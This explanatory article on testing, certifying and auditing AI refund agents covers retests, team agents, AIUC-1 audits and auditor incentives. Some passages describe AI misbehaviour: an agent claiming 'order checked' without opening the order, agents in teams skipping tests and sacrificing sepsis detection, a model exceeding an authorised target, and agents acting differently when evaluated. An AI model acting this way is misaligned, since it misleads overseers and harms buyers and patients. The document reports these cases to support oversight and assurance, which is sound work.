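Replacing the test conversations costs money, mostly for human work. If a person needs five minutes to establish the correct outcome of each conversation, a new set of 7,800 takes 650 hours, or $26,000 at $40 an hour. Computing costs vary much more. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that one benchmark run of Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task and took 45 minutes per task. At that price, 7,800 trials would cost about $207,000, more than the agent's annual fee.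 Refund conversations are far shorter than those tasks and should cost a small fraction of that. For an agent that does long research or programming jobs, though, repeating a large test may be unaffordable. Unlike the makers of public benchmarks, a retailer gets new test material every month from customer conversations that no model has seen.

A vendor can also submit a better agent than the one it sells. It might use a more expensive model setting, add stricter instructions or have staff watch the replies. The set-up can make a large difference to the score even when the vendor doesn't intend to deceive. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out unfamiliar environments. MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, points out that the model ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models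 on the same chart had less favourable conditions. Using the adapter is fair if the product works that way too, but a buyer has to know about it. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies often publish agents' scores with very little information about prompts, tools or method.

The simplest protection is for the tester to use an ordinary customer account, as a mystery shopper would, instead of a copy the vendor has set up for the test. If the vendor has to supply a copy, the tester can later repeat a random sample of the test on the live agent. If the live agent performs clearly worse, it is not the same agent as the copy.

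### Changes after the test

A test result describes the agent as it was on the day of the test, and the retailer may not know when the agent changes. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The card's list of corrections shows that by 11 June the company had changed how some of the model's safeguards behaved (Anthropic, 2026), without changing the model's name.

A model sold under one name can also behave differently depending on how it is accessed. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when Anthropic's filters flagged a prompt in the company's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, but when they flagged a prompt sent through the API, which outside software uses, the prompt was refused. Evaluators who used the apps had to search separate log entries to find out which model had answered. A vendor that tested its agent through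 one of these routes and sold it through the other would be selling a product it had not tested.

A new model version can be better on average but worse at something the buyer depends on. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and took fewer risky actions on its own initiative, but that it was slightly easier for the business using it to corrupt with harmful instructions, and slightly more likely to discourage or lecture users. OpenAI reported that going beyond an authorised target fell from 48% of cases to none with GPT-6 Astra. However, GPT-6 Astra never succeeded at 147 of the 507 business tasks described earlier, compared with 45 for the older GPT-5.4. A retailer that switched its agent from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra could find that the agent now always failed at some tasks it used to complete at least occasionally.

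The retailer can cause similar problems itself. Suppose it raises the limit on automatic refunds from $500 to $2,000, and the average wrongful refund rises from $400 to $1,000. Even if the failure rate stays within the tested bound of 0.06%, the plausible loss grows from $48,000 to $120,000 a year. The failure rate may also exceed that bound, because larger refunds attract more fraud and the test contained no claims of that size.

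Different changes call for different retests:

| Change | What the old result no longer covers | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every decision the model makes | The full test |
| New instructions or refund policy | The affected conversations, and possible side effects on others | Affected types, plus a random sample of the rest |
| New tool or source of data | When the agent uses it, and what attackers can do through it | Performance evaluation and red teaming |
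| Higher spending limit | Claims above the old limit | New scenarios with larger claims, and a check of the new limit |

Before running a full test, the retailer can give the same 1,000 past conversations to the old and new versions and look only at those where one version was right and the other wrong. If 15 went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, the new version is almost certainly worse, because random variation would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. This comparison catches large changes quickly, but it can't replace the full test.

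### Agents that work in teams

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. The retailer might use one to read the customer's request, one to check for fraud and one to send the refund. Each could pass its own test, but the team could still fail because each agent leaves a problem to the others.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients among the 100 test records, and nobody else, would already cost $1,445 per patient. The experimenters wanted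 to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. In the team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmer agents each completed one.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's, averaged over about 30 runs of each set-up. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on another, and a test of the single agent doesn't predict either gap.

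Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to assume that a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to four points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. Another language model identified the behaviours from the transcripts. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which may have exaggerated the connection between the behaviours and the scores. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

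The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. Even so, the team built on Claude Opus 4.6 remained eight points behind the single agent in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

The experiments forced a choice between safety and cost in programming tasks and, in a third set of tests, consulting proposals, so they do not show how large the gap would be for refunds. But a calculation shows why the retailer should test the whole team. Suppose customers make 10,000 invalid claims a year, and the fraud agent and the refund agent each miss 1% of them when working alone. If both check every claim and their mistakes are unrelated, about one claim a year will get past both. If the refund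 agent stops checking because it assumes the fraud agent has done so, 100 will, at a cost of $40,000. Separate tests of the two agents would give the same results in both cases. The fault would appear in the messages between them, where an agent mentions a suspicious claim and then passes it on without acting.

### Comparing the test with real use

The most dependable evidence comes from testing the agent as the retailer uses it, repeating the test after each change, and checking the result against logs of real conversations. Each log entry therefore has to record which version of the agent handled the conversation, what order information it received, which other agents were involved and what it paid. Without the version, the retailer can't tell whether a rise in failures began with an update.

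Customers will probably complain if the agent refuses a valid refund, but probably not if it sends them $400 by mistake. Staff therefore can't rely on complaints and have to grade a random sample of conversations from the logs, using the same definition of failure as the test. If they check 5,000 and the true failure rate is no higher than the test's upper bound of 0.06%, they should find at most three wrongful refunds on average, and would find eight or more only about 1% of the time. If they do find eight, the test result almost certainly no longer describes the agent.

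To find out why, the retailer can compare the failure rate for each type of conversation with the rate in the test. If each type fails as often as it did in the test but gift-card conversations have become more common, the agent has not changed, and the retailer only has to recalculate its expected loss. If the rate has risen within each type, the agent or its customers are behaving differently from the test. Staff can then replay the failed conversations and a random sample of successful ones in the test system. If the agent makes fewer mistakes there than it did with real customers, the cause may be evaluation awareness or a difference in set-up. If it makes the same mistakes, the original scenarios were probably too easy.

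Real incidents can change even a well-informed tester's judgement. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests. A retailer can respond faster and more narrowly. If gift-card refunds start to go wrong, it can send those refunds to staff the same day and let the agent continue with its other work while the tester prepares new scenarios.

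## Choosing a standard and a third-party tester

A retailer whose staff can't copy a payment system, write test conversations and grade the results needs an outside tester. It can hire one to examine the agent, or rely on a certificate the vendor already has. A certificate is a tester's statement that a product or organisation met a published standard at a given time. It costs the buyer little, because the vendor gets it once and shows it to every client. But the standard may not cover the buyer's concerns, and the vendor may be selling a different agent from the one that was certified.

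### Who sells audits of agents

AIUC, which combines a standard, audits and insurance, launched AIUC-1, its standard for agents, in 2025. Schellman (2026) announced on 3 February that it had become the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. Sensiba has since joined as an auditor and lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as others. The British standards body BSI also sells an audit of vendors' policies and controls, which it describes in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and the assurance company LRQA has advertised for pilot clients.

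There is less information about the customers. LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its voice agents after certification. Neither LRQA nor Sensiba says how many agents have been certified. Sensiba and BSI advertise their audits without a price, so a vendor has to ask for a quote. The work typically takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Sigman works for Schellman, which sells the audits, so this estimate may be optimistic, and a vendor with poor records should probably allow longer.

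### How AIUC-1 certification works

AIUC reproduced the July 2026 version of the standard in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. That version has 51 active requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Each requirement lists things the vendor should do and often others it may do. Which requirements apply depends on what the agent can do and where it works.

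Certification begins when the vendor and its auditor agree on which agent to assess. The vendor then collects evidence such as policies, technical documents and earlier test results, and fixes whatever is missing. According to Sigman, AIUC's own staff help with this. AIUC then tests the agent for invented answers, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to attacks. An outside auditor examines the evidence, which Sensiba says includes the code, settings and logs of the agent in use. The auditor sends its report to AIUC, which decides whether to issue the certificate.

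For the refund agent, the most relevant requirements concern tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software. Requirement D003 requires the vendor to restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each call before it runs, cap the number and value of transactions, and log every call. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. D004 requires an outside tester to try to make the agent exceed its authority. AIUC gives an unauthorised refund as an example and says the test report should record the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. It leaves the organisation using the agent to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

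D004 is one of six requirements for outside testing at least every three months. The other five cover attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented answers, and any further risks on the vendor's list. A retailer can ask the vendor to add wrongful refunds to that list. Otherwise the vendor could pass every test without anyone counting wrongful refunds, the failure that costs this retailer the most.

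Trout and colleagues report that certification depends on reaching set scores in standardised performance evaluations, but the requirements that AIUC submitted contain no such scores. The evidence requirement for invented answers, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, also sets no maximum failure rate. The vendor needs only a report that covers the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress of repairs. Two certified agents could therefore have very different failure rates, and a buyer who wants to compare them needs the scores behind the certificates. Sensiba advertises "thousands of adversarial prompts", but these do not measure how often an agent fails with ordinary customers.

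AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The July 2026 release added two requirements for agents that write software. Under A008, the vendor should detect passwords and access keys that users paste in, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and securely store any that the agent needs. Under B010, the agent should by default write database queries that resist tampering, use established login software instead of inventing its own, and avoid risky outside packages, for instance by checking that a package exists before recommending it. Both requirements concern safeguards, and neither includes a count of how often the agent writes unsafe code, so a company buying a coding agent still has to measure that.

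The audit is annual and AIUC's tests are quarterly, so a fault introduced just after a test can go unnoticed for three months. In that time the retailer's agent handles 50,000 conversations. If an update raises its failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, the retailer loses $200,000 before the next test instead of $20,000. AIUC-1 also requires a named person to approve important changes, such as a 10% movement in test performance. That threshold is far too coarse for refunds, because the same rise in failures lowers the agent's success rate only from 99.9% to 99%.

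### What the vendor decides

The vendor has a lot of influence over what its certificate means. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products counts as one and which to certify. The vendor can also choose which tools, data flows and uses the audit covers. A vendor could certify its customer-service agent while it only answers questions, then sell the retailer a version connected to payment software. The certificate would be genuine, but the agent's handling of refunds would be untested.

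To rule this out, the retailer can compare the audit's scope with its own order, line by line: the agent, the model version, the tools and permissions, and the data the agent can read. Zeltser warns that a report that mentions only "the agent" probably does not cover what the buyer will use. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

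The vendor chooses its auditor, and the auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC accredits the auditors. It let Sensiba start with provisional accreditation, with full accreditation to follow once Sensiba completes an observed audit. AIUC also tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so a buyer should find out who paid whom before relying on the result.

AIUC says in its submission that certificates should inform a buyer's judgement and never replace it, and that a vendor's certificate does not by itself show that a particular client has set up the agent safely. The retailer might load an out-of-date refund policy, or give the agent a higher spending limit than the auditor saw, without affecting the certificate.

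### One failure under four standards

Vendors may instead point to one of three more general frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance, and nobody certifies compliance with it. STAR for AI is a certification scheme run by an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance, and deals mainly with cybersecurity.

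To see how they differ, suppose the refund agent tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 90 days, when the real limit is 30. Researchers call such an invented answer a hallucination. Trout and colleagues examined how all four documents treat this kind of failure, and the last column applies their findings to the false promise.

| Document | What it requires or recommends on invented answers | What a vendor following it could show the retailer |
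|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Does not mention them; requires the organisation to define and document how it checks its AI systems | A written procedure for checking the agent, and records of its use |
| NIST framework | Names them as a risk, under the term "confabulation", and recommends ways to measure and reduce them | The vendor's own measurements, if it chose to make any |
| STAR for AI | Covers them only through a general control on invalid outputs | Evidence that it checks the agent's outputs before using them |
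| AIUC-1 | Requires specific safeguards, such as citing sources, and outside tests every three months | A test report on the agent, with a record of repairs |

Only AIUC-1 reliably gives the retailer a test of how often this agent makes things up, though the test may not use the retailer's policy. ISO/IEC 42001 is useful because a vendor that follows it should have somebody responsible for noticing the false promise, finding the cause and checking the fix. This matters more over a three-year contract than in the week of the purchase. Zeltser advises buyers to check for both.

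ISO/IEC 42001 also has more independent oversight. National accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify against it, and BSI has published an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, on the competence and rigour those firms need. A retailer can therefore be more confident that two ISO auditors would reach the same verdict, though that verdict concerns the vendor's procedures and not the agent's behaviour.

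STAR for AI falls somewhere in between. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tell auditors to confirm that a vendor's controls undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and to look for records of attacks staged by outside specialists. Those records would be worth reading, but a vendor could satisfy the scheme with attacks aimed at stealing customer data, without ever testing what the agent says about returns. *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, a companion document for companies that buy AI, tells auditors to check that the buyer has written audit requirements into its purchasing policies and contracts.

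Trout and three co-authors of the comparison work for AIUC. They disclose the conflict, apply the same criteria to all four documents, and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and keeps changing. Their descriptions of what each document contains are easy to check. The finding most favourable to AIUC-1, that it alone makes certification depend on set scores, is harder to check without seeing those scores.

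### What a tester can conclude from its level of access

A tester can reach much stronger conclusions if the vendor lets it see more. A tester that can only send queries poses as a customer and observes the replies and payments, which is enough to estimate a failure rate if it runs enough realistic conversations. But if the agent never pays out more than $500, the tester can't tell whether the payment software enforces that limit or the model has so far followed an instruction to stay within it.

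A tester can answer part of that question from the logs. They may contain a conversation in which the agent tried to send $900 and the payment software rejected it. A tester who saw only what the customer saw would think the agent had correctly refused. With the logs, the tester would know that the agent failed and a safeguard blocked the payment. The $900 could be sent if that safeguard were ever misconfigured.

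AIUC recommends that testers work from records of what the agent received, which tools it called, what permissions it used, and what happened as a result. It advises against relying on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, because this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. For example, an agent could write "order checked, customer eligible" without opening the order.

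Access to settings and code lets the tester confirm the spending limit directly and establish which model and instructions the agent uses. Internal documents and interviews with the vendor's staff may also reveal that the agent paid twice at another client, that an earlier test went badly, or that alerts for large refunds go to an inbox nobody reads. Test conversations could not reveal the unread inbox, however many the tester ran. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers offer meaningfully lower premiums in return for deeper access, which would give vendors a reason to accept the inconvenience and security risk.

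*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the research institute AVERI, proposes a common scale of assurance for audits of the leading AI companies. Its AI Assurance Levels run from 1 to 4. A level 1 audit examines particular systems over a limited period, while level 4 requires continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. A buyer could use a similar scale for tests of an agent. An agent might pass after two weeks of queries or after six months in which the tester has access to logs and staff, but a vendor hiding a problem would find the first pass much easier to get.

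Companies that train leading models have recently begun to offer outside evaluators much deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should examine the material and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators to understand how tests go wrong and to hold no shares in the company. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them.

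METR's first report after this announcement was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Without that right, readers might have assumed the published evidence was all there was.

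OpenAI followed in November, on narrower terms, with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covering work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months under agreed limits on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

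Apollo considered it essential that OpenAI let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A retailer can ask for the same on a smaller scale, so that if the vendor withholds logs or earlier test results, the tester is free to say so in its report. The retailer can then decide whether to insist on seeing them or to treat the result as coming from a test by queries alone.

### Tests of the model and tests of the agent

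These agreements concern model providers. A vendor whose agent runs on a model that METR or Apollo has examined may be tempted to cite that work, and it can truthfully claim that independent experts have tested the underlying technology. But those experts were asking different questions from a buyer's or insurer's. The outside assessments that OpenAI arranged for GPT-5, for example, covered how long the model could work alone, whether it schemed or deceived, and whether it could plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

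Apollo argues for deeper access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), on the grounds that testing a finished model shortly before release misses some of the most serious dangers, which may arise while a company is still developing the model and using it internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* likewise assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The findings matter to governments and the public, but a retailer cannot use them to estimate how many wrongful refunds to expect.

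Suppose two vendors build refund agents on the same model. One uses ordinary software to check each claim against the order record before issuing a refund, and the other leaves the decision to the model. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both agents, so it can't show which will lose the retailer more money. AIUC likewise argues in its submission that an assessment of the model alone cannot establish whether a company has adequate control of the agent it has built or bought.

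For some risks, though, the provider should do the testing. A company that sells refund agents is unlikely to have the expertise to find out whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. In AIUC-1's two requirements on misuse for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction, the main evidence is the provider's own test results. The retailer can accept those results for the risks they cover and still require a separate test of the agent for everything that depends on its tools, instructions and policy.

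### Choices for a small buyer

Testing costs about the same for a small shop as for a large one, but the small shop has less to lose. At the same average loss of $400 per failure, a shop with 10,000 customer conversations a year, a twentieth of the retailer's number, would lose $4,000 a year with an agent that fails 0.1% of the time and $40,000 with one that fails 1% of the time. A full test of 7,800 conversations takes $26,000 of staff time, which is more than the better agent's mistakes would cost in six years.

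The cheapest option is to rely on a certificate. This is reasonable for failures that don't depend much on the individual client, such as leaking one customer's data to another or obeying a hidden instruction in a receipt. The shop has to check the certificate's scope and date and ask for the latest quarterly results, which might take an afternoon. It will still know almost nothing about how well the agent applies the shop's own refund policy.

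Several shops that use the same vendor could share a test. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for banks mentions pooled audits, according to AIUC's submission. If ten shops each contribute 780 conversations, the cost falls to $2,600 each. Three wrongful refunds in the 7,800 conversations would be just few enough to show that the average failure rate across the group is below 0.1%.

One shop's failure rate can be much higher than the group's average. If all three failures came from one shop with an unusual policy on discounted bundles, the best estimate of that shop's failure rate is 0.38%, and the upper bound is 7.75/780, or about 1%. At that upper bound, it could lose $40,000 a year with an agent that passed the group's test. The other nine shops had no failures, but with 780 conversations each, their upper bounds are still 0.38%, or about $15,000 a year. Sharing a test works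 better for attacks and for faults such as duplicate payments, where a weakness in the vendor's software is likely to affect every client. Even then, any weakness the test misses will go undetected at all ten shops. AIUC itself warns that reliance on a few testers or methods can produce "correlated false confidence".

The shop can also run a short test itself, using 500 past conversations and a trial copy of the agent connected to invented orders. Working out the correct results takes five minutes per conversation, or about 42 hours and $1,700 in total, plus the time to run the conversations. A test this small cannot prove that an agent is good. Even if the agent makes no wrongful refunds in the test, the upper bound on its wrongful refund rate is 0.6%, or $24,000 a year.

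The test is much better at catching a bad agent. Suppose the shop accepts any agent that makes at most one wrongful refund in the 500 conversations. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes 91% of the time, while one with a rate of 1% passes only 4% of the time. The $1,700 test gives the shop a very good chance of avoiding an agent that would cost it an extra $36,000 a year.

AIUC, which would profit from more outside audits, recommends them mainly where a company lacks the skill, independence or access to do the work itself, or where an agent has unusual power or could affect many people. A small shop can judge its own refund policy, probably better than any tester it could hire, but it is less likely to know how to attack an agent or inspect the vendor's code. It therefore makes sense for the shop to use the certificate or a shared test as evidence about security, test the refund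 policy in-house, and have the payment software stop automatic refunds at a daily total the shop can afford to lose.

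## Who pays the tester and how that affects the result

A certificate is useful to a small shop only if the tester would have refused to certify a bad agent. The vendor usually chooses the tester and pays the fee, which gives the tester a reason not to refuse. Suppose a tester charges $40,000 a year to put the refund agent through 7,800 conversations. Staff time costs $26,000, so the tester earns $14,000 each year the vendor returns. If the tester fails the agent, the vendor can hire a more lenient one.

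A dishonest competitor could check 500 conversations for $1,700 and make up the rest. It could then charge $15,000 and earn almost as much as the honest tester, which can't match that price without losing money.

A vendor can also skip outside testing. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules".

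### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects testers comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator.

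Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened even though auditors could lose their licence for filing inaccurate reports and no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system with four changes:

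- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- From the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

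The other 240 plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

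The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants in the new system, so the change can't be due to better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings under the old system account for part of the average fall, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

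The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off power, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A retailer that demands an honest test report but buys the agent regardless of the results shouldn't expect the vendor to improve the agent.

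Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody repeated the readings. Even with repeat readings, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients unless auditors were assigned at random.

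The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the improvement might fade after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Copying the system for AI agents would be harder, because Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to accept an auditor.

### How a weak certificate attracts the worst applicants

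Lenient testing also affects which vendors apply. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, studied about half a million popular websites, some with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe. The data came from SiteAdvisor, which gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on test computers to look for spyware. Of the 924 sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

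Suppose 100 vendors sell AI refund agents, and 20 of the agents are bad. Most good vendors rely on their reputation, so only 20 of the 80 apply for a certificate, while 15 of the 20 bad ones apply because they have no other way to reassure buyers. If the tester passes every applicant, 15 of the 35 certified agents (43%) are bad, compared with 5 of the 65 uncertified ones (8%), so a buyer would do better to avoid certified agents.

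A strict test reverses this. If good agents fail in 0.02% of conversations and bad ones in 1%, about 19 of the 20 good applicants would pass the full test of 7,800 conversations, and almost certainly none of the bad ones would.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. But the failure rate doesn't show whether the right sites failed. Edelman also found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

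A better objection is that SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board Edelman sat on, measured things that TRUSTe's rules didn't cover. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules. That makes the study weaker evidence of lax enforcement, but visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were still misled.

BBBOnLine, which ran a rival seal, checked applicants more thoroughly, and only three of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy. The upper bound on the rate of untrustworthy sites is 7.75/287, or 2.7%, so its sites were clearly better than TRUSTe's but possibly no better than sites without a seal. The checks were slow, few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

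Edelman classed none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. These figures assume that sites had always behaved as they did at the time of the study. Visitors who judged the seal by its early members would have trusted it too much. Similarly, the well-known companies that adopt a new AI standard first are poor evidence about the vendors certified later.

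A recent dispute concerns compliance reports that may have involved no real testing. The start-up Delve sold software that helped companies obtain these reports quickly, including SOC 2 reports, which cover how a company protects its clients' data. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the start-up invented evidence for its clients' security audits and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and that audit firms then approved those conclusions without proper checks.

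Delve disputed the accusations and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Templates could explain identical wording, but not the more serious charge of invented evidence, which rests on the claims of an anonymous accuser. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves face legal claims and regulatory action. A retailer that accepted such a report for its refund agent could therefore lose money on the refunds and have to defend its decision to trust the report.

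### Does AIUC have enough to lose?

Security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC has conflicts of interest at every step because its roles range from writing the standard to arranging the insurance, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The article itself compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many investments inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

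AIUC's founders responded to the comparison with rating agencies in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has invested in AIUC. They confirmed that the company building the agent pays for certification, at five to six figures a year. But they argued that the rating agencies risked only their reputation, while AIUC will lose income if the agents it approves cause large insurance losses. They model AIUC on Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded to set safety standards for electrical products after faulty wiring burned down houses.

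AIUC's founders described a plan to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of an insurer. The insurer, not AIUC, pays the claims. AIUC's pay would depend on the insurer's profit from those policies, so AIUC would earn much less or nothing after large losses. If losses continued, insurers would stop working with it.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* identifies the insurer as Beazley. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, also names Beazley in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) and says the insurer would be liable for the claims. It relies on unnamed media reports for this, but its account fits what the founders said.

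AIUC's stake gives it a reason to test accurately, and that reason is stronger when its insurance income is large relative to its certification fees. Suppose a vendor pays $60,000 for certification and $50,000 for insurance, and AIUC earns a 20% commission on the insurance if losses stay low. If AIUC refuses the certificate, it immediately loses $70,000. If it certifies a bad agent, it risks the $10,000 commission and some goodwill with the insurer. If certification cost $10,000 and insurance cost $300,000, AIUC would risk a $60,000 commission to earn a $10,000 fee, and the founders' argument would be much stronger.

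Some of the buyer's losses may not affect AIUC. If a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, there is no policy to claim on. If the policy covers only legal claims against the vendor, a retailer's repeated $400 losses will not affect AIUC's commission if the retailer doesn't sue. Reinsurance News reports that AIUC ties the price and availability of insurance to the audit, which gives the vendor another reason to want a lenient result.

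The outside auditors don't remove the problem. Schellman says it has no conflicts of interest because it only assesses clients and doesn't advise them. It therefore doesn't audit its own advice, but it still depends on repeat business. AIUC itself recommends transparency about testers' independence and conflicts of interest. The insurer has the most direct interest in accurate results, since it pays when they are wrong, and it could hire another tester to check a sample of AIUC's work.

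### Comparing the remedies

Buyers and insurers can make testers less dependent on vendors in several ways. The costs below are for the refund agent.

| Remedy | Approximate cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer or insurer appoints the tester | $40,000 for a full test | A vendor can't host a separate test for every client |
| Shared fund pays | $40,000 per agent, plus administration | Nobody can make vendors join |
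| Another tester repeats part of the test | $2,600 in staff time for each agent retested | The vendor must keep the tested version available |
| Tester releases the full report | A few hours to remove confidential details | A false report looks as convincing as a true one |
| Tester is liable for negligence | Higher testing fees | Negligence is hard to prove |

If someone other than the vendor appoints the tester, the tester no longer wins repeat business by being lenient towards the vendor. The vendor can still pay, as long as the fee is fixed in advance and due whatever the result. An insurer is well placed to choose the tester because it deals with many AI agents and loses money if it underestimates a risk. But the insurer would be able to charge more after a harsh result, so the vendor should be able to see the report and challenge mistakes.

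A shared fund comes closest to the Gujarat system. If 50 vendors each paid in $45,000 a year, the fund would have $2.25 million, enough for 50 tests at $40,000 each and $250,000 for staff to assign the testers at random. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money themselves. For AI agents, a large insurer or a group of big buyers would probably have to start the fund and refuse to deal with vendors that didn't contribute.

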